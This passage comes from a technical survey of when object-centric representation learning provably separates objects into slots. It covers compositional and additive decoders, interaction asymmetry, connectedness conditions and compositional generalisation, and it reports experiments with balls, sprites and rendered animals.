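(∂x1/∂s)(∂y1/∂t) + (∂y1/∂s)(∂x1/∂t) = 0.

Code B violates this equation, because the left side is 1 when s = x1 and t = y1. Together, the equations force both of the red ball's coordinates to depend on the same learned slot. This conclusion holds for each scene separately. To get one matching for all scenes, Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the support is connected and that each slot's image determines that slot's value.

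Sufficient nonlinearity therefore also prevents an object from being split across slots. On the bar display, all second derivatives are zero, so an additive decoder can reconstruct it perfectly with Code B or Code C. A compositional decoder excludes Code C even on this display, so each theorem covers some scenes that the other doesn't.

Additivity rules out occlusion. When the red ball covers a pixel, the blue ball's position no longer affects that pixel's colour, so the blue ball's contribution depends on where the red one is. Transparent objects satisfy additivity only when their colours add exactly. However, if a researcher knows how the contributions combine, they can sometimes be made additive. For example, when light from a lamp passes through two tinted panes, the fractions they transmit multiply, and taking the logarithm of each pixel turns the product into a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues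 note that their results apply after any known one-to-one transformation of this kind.

### Interaction asymmetry

Compositional and additive generators share a principle that Brady and colleagues (2024) state as "Parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts". For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half, but the car can drive past a building without affecting it.

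They measure the complexity of an interaction by the order of the derivatives needed to detect it. Let A and B be two groups of latent numbers.

- **Order 0:** the groups have no interaction if no pixel responds to both, so (∂f/∂z_i) ⊙ (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for every i in A and j in B, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.
- **Order 1:** the groups have at most first-order interaction if ∂²f/∂z_i∂z_j = 0. A pixel may respond to both groups, but a change in one never alters its response to the other.
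- **Order n:** for n of 1 or more, the groups have at most nth-order interaction if every derivative of order n + 1 that involves both groups is zero.

Interaction asymmetry of order n then requires two conditions. Any two different slots have at most nth-order interaction, and in every scene, the two parts of a slot interact at order n + 1 however the slot is divided. The second condition must also hold after any invertible linear change of coordinates inside a slot. Otherwise the display with bars for x1 + y1 and x1 − y1 would count as a single object, because x1 and y1 share pixels even though their sum and difference don't.

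With n = 0, the first part is compositionality. Brady and colleagues prove that the second part is equivalent to irreducibility when it must hold under all such changes of coordinates, so the assumptions are exactly those of the 2023 theorem. With n = 1, the first part is additivity. Sufficient nonlinearity implies both the second part and a technical condition called sufficient independence, which stops the higher derivatives of different slots from cancelling one another. Brady and colleagues conjecture that sufficient nonlinearity is strictly stronger than these two conditions together. If so, their theorem covers more generators than the one for additive decoders.

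The proof strategy is the same for every order n. If a code spreads one object over two learned slots, some pair of the object's parts interacts at order n + 1 in the true generator. The learned decoder allows interactions of at most order n between slots, so it can't reproduce the image unless a re-coding removes the interaction. Sufficient independence and the requirement on changes of coordinates prevent such a re-coding. Brady and colleagues complete the proof for n = 0, 1 and 2, given conditions on the shape of the support, and conjecture that the strategy works for larger n.

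The gain at order 2 is clear from the general form of the generators it allows:

f(z) = f_1(z_1) + … + f_K(z_K) + Σ_α c_α z^α.

Each term z^α is a product of latent numbers of total degree at most n, and c_α is a fixed image. For n = 0 and n = 1 there are no terms that combine slots. For n = 2 they are products of one number from each of two slots. Light of brightness s behind a pane of tint t has this form, since the visible light is s(1 − t) = s − st. (The theorem would also require the lamp and the pane to have third-order interactions of their own, which this formula lacks.)

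Order 2 still doesn't cover moving objects that overlap. If the red ball hides the blue one, the picture contains the product of the red ball's outline and the blue ball's image, and neither is a polynomial in the positions. The formula therefore excludes exact occlusion at every finite order. The same applies to a reflection that slides across one object as another moves. The principle is general, but Brady and colleagues prove it only for a narrow class of pictures.

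### Counting shared pixels instead

Matthes and colleagues organise these conditions into four types of independence between slots, each with its own version of irreducibility. Type D requires slots to affect disjoint sets of pixels and is the same as compositionality. Type H_n sets to zero all derivatives of order n that involve two slots, so H_2 is additivity and H_3 corresponds to order 2 in the numbering of Brady and colleagues. The theorem for Type H_n assumes a separability condition, which is similar to sufficient nonlinearity but slightly weaker. The other two types restrict which pixels the objects share, but not how objects combine within a pixel.

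Type M, for mutual non-inclusion, requires that for any two numbers in different slots, neither number's set of responding pixels contains the other's, though the sets may overlap. Two balls that partly cover each other can meet this condition, while an object visible only through its reflection in another object does not. The theorem also requires the learned decoder's Jacobian to have no more non-zero entries than the true one. For the two balls, this excludes Code C, whose columns each combine a red and a blue column and so have twice as many non-zero entries. A further condition excludes cases in which mixed columns cancel. A drawback of Type M is that it depends on the coordinates chosen inside each slot.

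Type S, for sparsity gap, compares coordinate systems by how sparse they make the Jacobian. The slots are independent if the sparsest Jacobian in coordinates that keep them separate always has strictly fewer non-zero entries than the Jacobian in any coordinates that mix them.

Suppose two balls move only up and down, each affects 100 pixels, and they share 30 of these. The Jacobian has 200 non-zero entries. Replacing one coordinate with a mixture of the two raises the total to 240, even if the responses cancel at all 30 shared pixels, because the mixed column still has 70 + 70 = 140 entries. If the balls shared 60 pixels, perfect cancellation would leave 40 + 40 = 80 entries in that column, and the total would fall to 180. Mixing therefore always raises the total when each object has one latent and shares fewer than half of its pixels. Above that level it may still do so, since perfect cancellation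 requires the two responses to be in the same ratio at every shared pixel.

With three or more objects, it isn't enough to check pairs. Matthes and colleagues give an example with six pixels and the columns (1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Adding any two columns gives four non-zero entries, more than the three in each column. But adding all three gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which has only three, so a mixture of all the objects has no more non-zero entries than a single column and there is no gap.

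Type D implies all the other conditions. H_2 implies H_3, H_3 implies H_4, and so on. Type S implies Type M, but only in the sparsest coordinates that keep the slots separate. The table shows what each condition allows in pictures. Each object is a slot, and any shadows fall on other objects, because a shadow on an empty background involves only one slot.

| Condition | Partial occlusion | Shadow | Reflection | Transparency |
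|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type D (order 0) | no | no | no | no |
| Type H_2 (order 1) | generally no | generally no | generally no | if colours add exactly, without refraction |
| Type H_3 (order 2) | not exactly | only as products of two latents | only as products of two latents | exact sums and products of two latents |
| Type M | yes | yes | unless an object is visible only in the reflection | unless one object's pixels lie inside another's |
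| Type S | if the gap remains | if the gap remains | if the gap remains | if the gap remains |

The more tolerant conditions put a stricter requirement on each object, because each theorem also requires the objects to be irreducible in the matching sense. Suppose the x1 and y1 bars in the bar display cross, so that each has 100 pixels and 10 of them respond to both. For Type D, the crossing joins the bars into one irreducible object, since the shared pixels have rows proportional to (1, 1). Code B then fails, because those pixels would respond to two slots. For Type S, the bars are separate objects, because keeping x1 and y1 apart gives the sparsest Jacobian, and Code B passes. Type S allows separate objects to share pixels, so the ten shared pixels can't also count as evidence that the bars are one object.

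### Does the contrast work when objects overlap?

Type S covers many scenes with overlap, but nobody knows how to train for it directly, since that would require searching over all coordinate systems in every scene. Matthes and colleagues tested whether the compositional contrast could be used instead. They drew latents from a standard normal distribution and passed them through an invertible network built so that a chosen share of its outputs depended on more than one slot. The data satisfied Type D only when there was no overlap. They then trained autoencoders on the reconstruction error plus the contrast, with two, three or five slots, two penalty strengths and five random starts.

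For small overlaps, models with low values of both losses recovered the slots, so the contrast was a usable substitute even though the true generator violated it. As the overlap grew, training more often settled on poor solutions. The results are encouraging for scenes in which objects touch only at their edges, but the data were lists of numbers, not images. A penalty on all sharing must also eventually conflict with accurate reconstruction as overlap grows.

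### Assumptions about the latents

The theorems so far assume almost nothing about how often each scene occurs. Another approach is to make assumptions about the distribution of the latents. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) replace the usual slot attention step with a probabilistic version that fits a mixture of bell curves to an image's features. Over the whole data set, the slots then also follow a mixture of bell curves. The decoder must be piecewise affine (made of linear pieces plus constants), as many standard networks are, and must map different slots to different images.

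Under these assumptions, Kori and colleagues show that the slots are identifiable up to their order and an affine map. This leaves less ambiguity than the slot-wise definition allows, and it excludes Code A because its cubic is not affine. The result requires the slots to follow such a mixture, which the uniform positions of the two balls do not. The decoder may let objects share pixels, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how they overlap.

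Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require the columns of the generator's Jacobian to be perpendicular, as Gresele and colleagues do. They also assume that any interaction between latents already appears when the latents vary one at a time. Under these assumptions, if the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian, each latent is identifiable up to order and its own reparametrisation.

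The proof is easiest for generators that preserve angles, because the map between two such models also preserves angles. After a suitable re-coding of each coordinate, independence implies that this map preserves volumes too, so it must be a rotation or reflection with a shift. The problem then reduces to linear independent component analysis, so the bell-curve exception returns.

Both assumptions matter for the two balls. If the balls have the same size and stand out equally from the background, the four columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular, since the balls affect different pixels and a round ball responds symmetrically to horizontal and vertical movement. But the columns for Code C are perpendicular too, because the sum and the difference of two perpendicular vectors of equal length are perpendicular. Only the assumption about the distribution excludes Code C, because its sums and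 differences are not independent.

For dependent latents, Simon and colleagues instead require that every combination of latent values can occur. Code C also fails this condition, since its pairs of sums and differences fill a diamond, not a square. They illustrate the need for such a condition with a ball on a field, whose position we can record as horizontal and vertical coordinates or as a distance and an angle. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions, so we can't choose between them from the picture alone.

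This result is not enough for slots because it guarantees only the coordinate-wise standard, which accepts Code B, and so does not show which coordinates belong to the same ball. Matthes and colleagues point out that perpendicular columns alone identify even distance-preserving generators only up to an affine map. They suggest that graphs of linked latents could help to combine the two kinds of assumption for objects with several latents, but they do not prove a theorem that combines them.

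## Must the same matching of slots hold for every scene?

The proofs of these theorems use derivatives, which describe one scene at a time, so they show only that each learned slot responds to exactly one ball in each scene. The definition also requires the same permutation and slot maps to work for every scene. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) call the weaker property local disentanglement and the stronger one global disentanglement.

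A code is locally disentangled if the Jacobian Dh of the entanglement map passes the block test at every training scene, even if the non-zero blocks change position between scenes. A globally disentangled code is always locally disentangled, but the converse can fail, either because the matching of slots to balls changes between scenes or because the matching stays the same while the coding inside a slot changes.

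### Scenes in separate pieces

In the earlier scenes where only the heights y1 (red) and y2 (blue) vary, suppose the balls are either both near the bottom or both near the top. A model stores (y1, y2) for the low scenes and (y2, y1) for the high ones. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix in the low scenes and the matrix that swaps the two coordinates in the high scenes. Both matrices pass the block test, but slot 1 holds the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other, so no single π works for every scene. The code is still smooth on the training scenes because none of them lies between the two groups. Lachapelle and colleagues' first counterexample has this form, with both latents at most 0 or both at least 1.

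An additive decoder can reconstruct all these pictures. The image for slot 1 shows a red ball when the stored height is low and a blue ball when it is high, and the image for slot 2 does the opposite. The two images always add up to the right picture, so additivity and perfect reconstruction don't prevent the slots from switching balls.

In the second counterexample, the matching stays fixed. The red ball can take any height, while the blue ball is either low or high. The model stores the true heights when the blue ball is low and subtracts 1 from both when the blue ball is high, so the Jacobian is the identity in every scene. But a value of −0.3 in slot 1 means the red ball is at −0.3 if the blue ball is low and at 0.7 if the blue ball is high, so slot 1 alone does not determine the red ball's height.

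An additive decoder can't use this code, because slot 1's image would have to show the red ball at two different heights for the same stored value. An additive decoder could work if the model subtracted 3 from the red height instead of 1. The stored values would then run from −1 to 1 when the blue ball is low and from −4 to −2 when it is high, so the decoder could treat the two ranges differently. Slot 1 would encode both the red ball's height and whether the blue ball was low or high.

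Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive decoders on scenes of this kind, in which one ball took any height and the other stayed in the bottom or top quarter of its range. The average matching score over ten runs was 69.5, with a standard error of 6.7, compared with 91.5 for the L-shaped support. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because in the run with the median score, each learned number still followed one ball. That run scored low because the score uses rank correlation, and the number that followed the ball with two bands did not consistently rise or fall with its height. A code that left the low band unchanged and reversed the order of heights in the high band would also lose rank correlation, but it would satisfy their definition of disentanglement, which allows any diffeomorphism on the heights that occur.

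### A connected support can fail too

In their third counterexample, the support is in one piece. Plot learned slot 1 horizontally and learned slot 2 vertically, and let the codes fill an arch, with two legs joined at the top. The true value of slot 1 equals the learned one. The true value of slot 2 follows one of two formulas:

- ((ẑ_2 + 1)² + 1)/2 on the left leg, across the top, and down the right leg as far as ẑ_2 = 0
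- exp(ẑ_2) on the rest of the right leg

At ẑ_2 = 0, both formulas and their first and second derivatives equal 1, so the join is smooth. The Jacobian is diagonal everywhere, and the matching never changes. But ẑ_2 = −1/2 represents 0.625 on the left leg and about 0.607 on the right, so interpreting slot 2 requires slot 1 to determine which leg applies.

The straight-line argument that settled this for the cube of two-ball scenes fails on the arch. Every path between the two points with ẑ_2 = −1/2 goes over the top, so ẑ_2 changes along the way. The zero derivatives show that slot 1 has no effect while slot 2 stays fixed, but we can't use them to compare the two legs.

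### Conditions that close the gap

Three conditions prevent these failures.

A support is path-connected if a continuous path of training scenes joins any two of them. On such a support, the matching of slots cannot switch between scenes. With two heights, the Jacobian of a locally disentangled code has its non-zero entries either on the diagonal or off it. Switching from the diagonal pattern to the other along a path would require both diagonal entries to reach zero before the others could become non-zero. The whole matrix would then be zero, which is impossible because h is a diffeomorphism and its Jacobian is always invertible. Lachapelle and colleagues prove the same for any number of slots.

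**Aligned-connected support.** The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues uses this condition, under which the scenes that share a value of one slot form a single connected piece. It excludes the arch, and it stops the coding of one ball from depending on another. Matthes and colleagues point out that neither kind of connectedness implies the other, as the examples confirm:

| Support | Path-connected | Aligned-connected | What a locally disentangled code can still do |
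|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls low or both high | no | yes | switch the matching |
| Red ball anywhere, blue ball low or high | no | no | switch the matching, or shift the red ball's code when the blue ball is high |
| Arch | yes | no | code one ball differently on each leg |
| L shape | yes | yes | neither |

**Injective slot decoders.** For additive models, Lachapelle and colleagues do without aligned-connectedness. They assume instead that the support is path-connected and that each slot's image determines the slot's value, in both the true generator and the learned decoder. Write f_k for the image that slot k contributes. Adding up small changes along paths through the support gives

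f̂_k(ẑ_k) = f_π(k)(z_π(k)) + c_k,

where c_k is a fixed image. The left side depends on ẑ_k alone. Two scenes on different legs of the arch with the same ẑ_2 must therefore have the same image for true slot 2, and so the same z_2.

This argument does not apply to the arch code because its decoder is not additive as a whole. The decoder passes the second-derivative test for additivity at every training code, but no single pair of slot images adds up to the picture on both legs. Penalties such as the compositional contrast are computed only at the codes encountered in training, so for the two balls the contrast could be zero all over the arch while slot 2 had different meanings on the two legs. An architecture that adds one image per slot rules this out.

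The images c_k add up to zero, so one slot may draw its ball on a background that is too bright if another draws its ball on one that is too dark, and the errors cancel in the finished picture. Lachapelle and colleagues saw artefacts of this sort in the separate slot images of their trained models.

An object that can return to the same place shows most clearly why slot decoders must be injective. Suppose the blue ball moves round a ring, and its true latents are its distance from the centre and the total angle it has turned, from 0° to 720°. The red ball climbs as the blue ball goes round, with a little slack. The blue ball looks the same at 30° and 390°, but the red ball's height shows which lap the blue ball is on, so the whole picture determines every latent. Suppose also that a model stores the blue ball's position in the picture. The support is path-connected and aligned-connected,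 and each learned slot depends on one ball. But the map from the blue ball's true latents to its learned slot is not one-to-one, so recovering the total angle takes both slots.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that each slot's image determines the slot's value if the whole generator is injective and, for every two values of a slot, some setting of the other slots occurs with both. The L shape meets the second condition, since every height of one ball occurs when the other is low. The ring does not, because 30° and 390° never occur with the red ball at the same height.

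### Balls that can trade places

In all these examples, the picture determines the true latents. This fails when both balls are red and can move anywhere in the picture, even if they never overlap, because f(z_1, z_2) = f(z_2, z_1). An encoder receives only the picture and returns one code, so it has to put the balls in some order.

If two identical balls move on the same vertical line, the encoder can always put the lower one in slot 1, and the code never jumps because the balls can't pass each other without overlapping. If the balls can move anywhere in the plane, every rule for assigning them to slots makes the code jump somewhere. Suppose the balls start at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), measured from the centre of the picture, and the pair rotates by half a turn. The last picture is identical to the first, so the encoder must return the same code. But if slot 1 had followed one ball smoothly,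 it would now hold the other ball's starting position, so the code must jump during the rotation.

If the rule puts the left-hand ball in slot 1, the jump comes after a quarter turn, when one ball is directly above the other. Slot 1 changes from about (0, −0.5) to about (0, 0.5) while the picture hardly changes. A different rule moves the jump but can't remove it. Researchers call this the responsibility problem, because it concerns which slot is responsible for which object. A neural network encoder is usually continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a very steep change.

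Mansouri and colleagues handle same-looking balls by combining a modified slot attention module, whose slots have no fixed order, with weak supervision from sparse perturbations. The model trains on pairs of images that differ in only a few object properties. The slots then need a consistent order only within each pair, not across all scenes. The method needs fewer perturbations than a comparable one that encodes each image as a single vector.

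### Stating the condition for the decoder

The decoder can draw the same picture from both slot orders, so it doesn't need a single order for each picture. The condition of Matthes and colleagues, f = f̂∘h, avoids the problem because it does not involve an encoder. Here h is any slot-by-slot map that satisfies the equation, rather than ĝ∘f. Under h, slot 1 follows the same ball throughout the half-turn. At the end, h gives the code with the slots exchanged, which is correct because the true latents have been exchanged as well.

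The local version of their definition takes any scene and any code that decodes to its picture. It requires a slot-by-slot map that sends the scene to that code and continues to give the right pictures for nearby scenes. Their theorem extends this to all scenes under four conditions:

- **The generator is continuous, and different scenes close to each other give different pictures.** This prevents the matching from switching. If ball 1 belonged to slot 1 in one region and to slot 2 in an overlapping region, moving it within the overlap would change neither slot, and the picture would stay the same.
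- **The scenes that share a value of one slot form a connected piece.** This is aligned-connectedness again, and it excludes the arch.
- **The decoder is a covering map.** Near any picture, the codes that decode to it lie in separate layers, and each layer is a one-to-one copy of the nearby pictures. Two identical balls give two layers, one for each order. Once we choose a code for one scene, its layer determines the code for nearby scenes, so the code can follow a moving scene without another choice.
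- **The set of scenes is simply connected.** It must be path-connected, and every closed loop in it must be able to shrink to a point. The code then returns to its starting value when the scene goes round a loop, so h gives each scene a single code.

Matthes and colleagues apply the theorem to two identical balls that move in a plane without overlapping, after noting that the required spaces are connected. However, the space of these scenes is not simply connected, because a loop in which one ball circles the other can't shrink to a point without a collision. The conclusion still holds under a weaker condition, given elsewhere in the paper, that the code returns to its starting value after any loop of scenes. Suppose a decoder's codes form one connected set, with exactly two codes for each picture. Half a turn of the pair exchanges the balls and takes the code to the picture's other code.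 A full circle is two half-turns, so it brings the code back, and the weaker condition holds for this decoder.

Occlusion is a different problem because even the first condition fails. If a small ball is completely hidden behind a large one, a whole region of positions for the small ball gives the same picture. Matthes and colleagues show that the decoder can still be disentangled on the scenes where the small ball is visible. The question of whether it is disentangled on scenes where the ball is hidden has no answer, because if the large ball moves slightly, the picture doesn't show whether the small one moved too.

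### An experiment with interchangeable balls

Matthes and colleagues trained an autoencoder with an additive decoder on 300,000 pictures of two balls. The balls could be anywhere without overlapping, and each could have any colour between green and red, so colour can't serve as a label for either ball. Each slot had three latents, two for position and one for colour.

The usual way to score a model is to train a second model to predict the true latents from the learned slots. That doesn't work directly here because each picture has two correct answers, so the researchers had to choose one of the two orderings for every picture. A fixed rule, such as putting the left-hand ball first, would make the answer unique, but its ordering would usually jump at different pictures from the encoder's. The second model would then have to reproduce a jump, and the score would fall even if the slots were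 perfectly separate.

They instead chose the ordering separately for each picture, to match the encoder's ordering convention as closely as possible. For each reconstructed picture, they computed the centre of mass of each ball and kept the ordering of the true latents that best fitted these centres. The score averaged 99.6 out of 100 over five runs. The reconstruction error was 1.30 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

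The score allows the slot ordering to change from picture to picture, so it can't penalise a model for switching the matching. That is reasonable for interchangeable balls, whose labels mean nothing. If the balls always had different colours, the same procedure could hide a failure of global disentanglement.

The researchers also varied one true latent at a time. Changing the first ball affected only learned slot 2, and changing the second affected only learned slot 1, with one exception. As the second ball moved sideways, the code jumped almost discontinuously about halfway across. On either side of the jump, only one slot responded to the movement. The reconstructions were accurate throughout, so someone following one slot through a video could lose track of the ball at the jump without seeing anything wrong in the images.

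## Does the match survive combinations of objects never seen in training?

The theorems so far cover only scenes that can occur in training. A model that satisfies the definition on those scenes can fail on a new scene, even one that contains only familiar objects in familiar positions.

### A code that passes only in training

Suppose the two balls move only up and down, and in every training picture they are at the same height, so y1 = y2. A model stores

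ẑ_1 = (y1 + y2)/2 and ẑ_2 = (3y2 − y1)/2.

Each learned number combines both heights, but in training the two heights are always equal. If both are t, then ẑ_1 = t and ẑ_2 = (3t − t)/2 = t, so each slot holds the height of one ball and the code meets the definition on the training data. The code also loses no information, because y1 = (3ẑ_1 − ẑ_2)/2 and y2 = (ẑ_1 + ẑ_2)/2.

A picture with the red ball at the top and the blue ball in the middle is the scene (1, 0), and its code is (0.5, −0.5). Neither number is the height of a ball, and moving either ball alone changes both slots. The matching decoder still reconstructs the picture exactly, so the failure doesn't show up in the reconstruction error, even on this new scene.

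Editing the code does reveal it. Suppose we combine slot 1 from a training picture with both balls at the top and slot 2 from one with both balls in the middle. The decoder turns the combined code, (1, 0), into the heights 1.5 and 0.5. The red ball is above the top of its range, and the blue ball is no longer in the middle.

The Jacobian test rejects this code even on the training scenes, since all four derivatives (1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 3/2) are non-zero. The test and the definition give different results because the training scenes form a line, and most of the derivatives describe movements off that line, which never occur. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such supports by requiring them to be regularly closed. Every training scene must then lie in, or at the edge of, a region where all the latents can vary freely, and a line contains no such region. The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues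 makes the same assumption.

### The set of all recombinations

Let Z_k be the set of values that slot k takes somewhere in training. The Cartesian-product extension of the training support is the set of all combinations of these values:

Z_CPE = Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_K.

When the two heights are always equal, the support is a diagonal line and its extension is the whole square. The L-shaped support, which leaves out scenes with both balls high, also extends to the whole square. The extension adds new combinations of slot values but no new values. If the red ball never rose above the middle in training, it would never do so in the extension either.

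A model generalises compositionally if it satisfies the definition on both the training support and the extension. The slot maps h_k already cover every value in Z_k, so they determine the correct code for each new scene. Under Wiedemer and colleagues' conditions on the training data, the extension equals the whole latent space.

Some recombinations may not be sensible scenes. If the balls could move anywhere but never overlapped in training, the extension would still include scenes with both balls in the same place. An additive decoder would add their colours instead of hiding one ball behind the other. Lachapelle and colleagues have to assume separately that every recombination is a reasonable scene.

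Generalising also requires some restriction on the generator. Suppose the balls gradually turn green as both rise above the middle. The L-shaped support contains no such scenes, so a generator with this rule produces the same training pictures as one without it, and no training method can distinguish the two. A model can therefore separate the slots perfectly in training and still draw the new scenes wrongly.

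### Why an additive decoder extends correctly

The argument is simplest on the L-shaped support. If the generator is additive, so that f(y1, y2) = f_1(y1) + f_2(y2), then

f(0.5, 0.5) = f(0.5, −0.5) + f(−0.5, 0.5) − f(−0.5, −0.5).

When a picture is the sum of the images of a red ball and a blue ball, the picture with both balls high equals the picture with only the red ball high, plus the picture with only the blue ball high, minus the picture with both low, because the images of the low balls cancel. Training includes the last three pictures but not the first. An additive decoder satisfies the same equation, with slot codes in place of heights. If the model has separated the slots and reconstructs the training pictures, its versions of those three are correct, so its picture with both balls high must be correct too.

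The argument takes more steps when the support is narrower. If the two heights never differ by more than 0.1 in training and we want the picture for (1, 0), we can start from (0, 0) and raise the red ball in steps of 0.1. Because the generator is additive, the change from each step does not depend on the blue ball. For example, the change from 0.1 to 0.2 is the difference between the training pictures for (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Adding ten such changes to the first picture gives the one we want. The generator and the decoder agree on every step, so they agree on the result.

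Wiedemer and colleagues do this with infinitesimal steps, equating the derivatives of the two functions with respect to one slot at a time and integrating them. Each slot's image then matches the true one up to the fixed images c_k, which also cancel in every new combination because they never change. Lachapelle and colleagues prove the same result under their own conditions. In their two-ball experiment, the additive decoder matched the slots better than the unrestricted one on held-out pictures with both balls high.

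Both versions of the argument need training pictures in which one ball has moved and the other has not. If the two balls are always at the same height, no such pictures exist and the conclusion can fail. Suppose slot 1 draws the left halves of both balls and slot 2 draws the right halves, each at the height stored in its slot. This decoder is additive, no pixel responds to both slots, and it reconstructs every training picture. But for the code (1, 0) it draws two balls cut in half, with the left halves at the top and the right halves in the middle. Wiedemer and colleagues state that their theorems allow a one-dimensional curve as the training support, but their proof differentiates with respect to one slot at a time, which requires a support where each slot can vary while the other stays fixed. Their experiments use such a support.

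### Training the encoder on recombined codes

Even if the decoder draws every recombination correctly, the encoder can still be wrong, because training makes it invert the decoder only on training pictures. Given a picture with both balls high, the encoder may return any code. The decoder form of the definition then holds on the extension, but the encoder form fails.

Wiedemer and colleagues close this gap with a second training objective, the compositional consistency loss:

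L_cons = E‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖².

Here z′ is a recombined code and E is the average over such codes. For each term, the procedure is:

1. Encode two training pictures, for example one with only the red ball high and one with only the blue ball high.
2. Build z′ by taking each slot at random from one of the two codes. One possible result has both balls high.
3. Decode z′ into a picture, and encode that picture again.
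4. Pair up the slots of the two codes, because the encoder may return them in a different order, and penalise the difference.

The decoder thus supplies the unfamiliar pictures that the training set lacks. But the loss measures only whether the encoder and decoder agree. The decoder that cuts balls in half could also reach zero loss, if the encoder returned (1, 0) for the picture of cut balls. The guarantee therefore depends on the decoder being right first, and the theorem has three steps:

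- **The slots match in training.** This holds if the generator is compositional and irreducible, the support is convex and includes every value of each slot, the decoder is compositional on the training codes, and reconstruction is perfect.
- **The decoder draws every recombination correctly.** This also requires the decoder to be additive.
- **The whole model satisfies the definition on the full latent space.** This also requires the consistency loss to be zero.

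The L-shaped support is not convex, because the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) crosses the missing quarter. But only the first step uses convexity, so for the L shape the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues can replace that step.

### Experiments with two sprites

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on 64 by 64 pixel images of two simple shapes on a black background. Each shape had five latents: horizontal position, vertical position, size, colour, and type (triangle or square). In the 100,000 training images, the two shapes had similar values for every latent except horizontal position, within a band of thickness 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers shifted one shape's horizontal position by half the range to keep the two apart. The unseen combinations in the test images came from outside the band.

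The first model, an autoencoder with an additive decoder, trained for 100 epochs on the reconstruction loss alone and for 200 more on both the reconstruction and consistency losses. The decoder rendered unseen combinations accurately without the consistency loss, but the full model reconstructed them badly until that loss was added. The slots matched the true objects best on unseen combinations when both losses were lowest. The compositional contrast, which measures how much slots share pixels, fell during training although no loss penalised it.

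The second test used Slot Attention, the object-finding module described earlier. Its usual decoder produces an image and a mask for each slot, then rescales the masks to add up to 1 at every pixel. This makes each slot's contribution depend on the other slots, so the decoder is not additive. Wiedemer and colleagues made it additive by computing each mask from its own slot alone. They also gave the slots fixed starting values instead of random ones, because the consistency loss is hard to minimise if the encoder can return different codes for the same picture.

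The table shows the results on unseen combinations. Both scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

| Version of Slot Attention | Match between learned and true slots | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss and fixed starting values | 0.94 | 0.92 |

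Making the decoder additive helped very little on its own. The slot score rose by 0.02, well within the variation between runs. This fits the theory, since both scores depend on the encoder, which additivity does not correct. The experiment does not show how much the consistency loss would help without an additive decoder.

The method has not scaled well so far. Wiedemer and colleagues note that, in more complex data, random recombination can produce implausible scenes, such as a picture with two backgrounds. According to the 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues, the loss was ineffective on images with more than two objects.

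### Objects that interact

The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues extends the result beyond additive decoders to generators whose slots have at most nth-order interaction, for n = 0, 1 or 2. If the true generator and the decoder both have this form on the whole latent space, and the support is regularly closed, then a decoder that separates the slots on the support also separates them on the extension.

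Limited interaction between slots makes the generator predictable on unseen combinations. With slot 1 fixed, the rate at which the picture changes with one of slot 1's numbers is a polynomial of fixed degree in slot 2. A small region of training scenes determines this polynomial, and therefore the rate for every value of slot 2.

In the earlier example of a lamp of brightness s behind a pane of tint t, the visible light changes with s at the rate 1 − t. If a certain brightness occurs in training only with tints between 0 and 0.2, the rate falls from 1 to 0.8. The rate must follow a straight line, and extending that line to a tint of 0.9 gives a rate of 0.1. In the additive case the line is flat, because the rate does not depend on the other slot.

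The restriction is hard to enforce in practice because it must hold for codes that never occur in training, while a penalty on the decoder acts only on codes that do. Building the exact formula into the decoder avoids this problem, but for interactions above first order, Brady and colleagues found such decoders hard to train even on toy data. They therefore tested their model only on whether it separated objects in familiar scenes. Their theorem also covers only the decoder, so the encoder needs separate treatment.

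### Could an encoder do it alone?

Many successful vision models have no decoder. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) examine whether building the right restrictions into the encoder could let such a model generalise in the same way. They conclude that restricting an encoder like this is much harder than restricting a decoder.

If a decoder has at most first-order interaction, the restriction on its second derivatives has the same form for every data set. The restriction also applies to recombined codes, which a researcher can construct without seeing the corresponding pictures.

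The encoder should satisfy the same restrictions as the inverse of such a generator. If there were as many pixel values as latents, the inverse would have a recognisable pattern in its first and second derivatives, and a researcher could train the encoder to have it. But images have far more pixel values than latents. Brady and colleagues prove that if the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latents, almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given point belong to the inverse of some permitted generator, so the pattern disappears. The two-ball pictures easily meet this condition, with 12,288 pixel values and four latents (4³ = 64).

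The pattern disappears because the inverse only has to be right on real pictures. The two-ball pictures form a four-dimensional surface in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and the inverse can do anything away from that surface, so the pattern survives only in directions along it. For unseen combinations those directions are unknown, so no penalty can be defined in terms of them. Ordinary training might still happen to find an encoder that generalises, so Brady and colleagues also ran experiments.

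The experiments used photorealistic computer-generated images of animals, with 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds, and held out certain combinations. The test of animals on new backgrounds, for instance, had 11,520 training images and 32,000 held-out ones. After training, a linear classifier read the labels from the slots, and an answer counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right. The table gives the percentage accuracy on held-out combinations for models trained from scratch. All of these models scored at least 99.8% on combinations seen in training.

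| What was new | Encoder with Slot Attention, trained on labels | Transformer encoder, trained on labels | Transformer encoder, trained with a decoder and no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 7.9 |
| Animal and texture | 53.2 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Pair of animals | 98.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

The encoders handled new pairs of animals, probably because the animals never hide one another. Each pixel therefore depends on at most one animal, which gives the generator's inverse a simpler structure. The encoders often failed on the other two kinds of combination.

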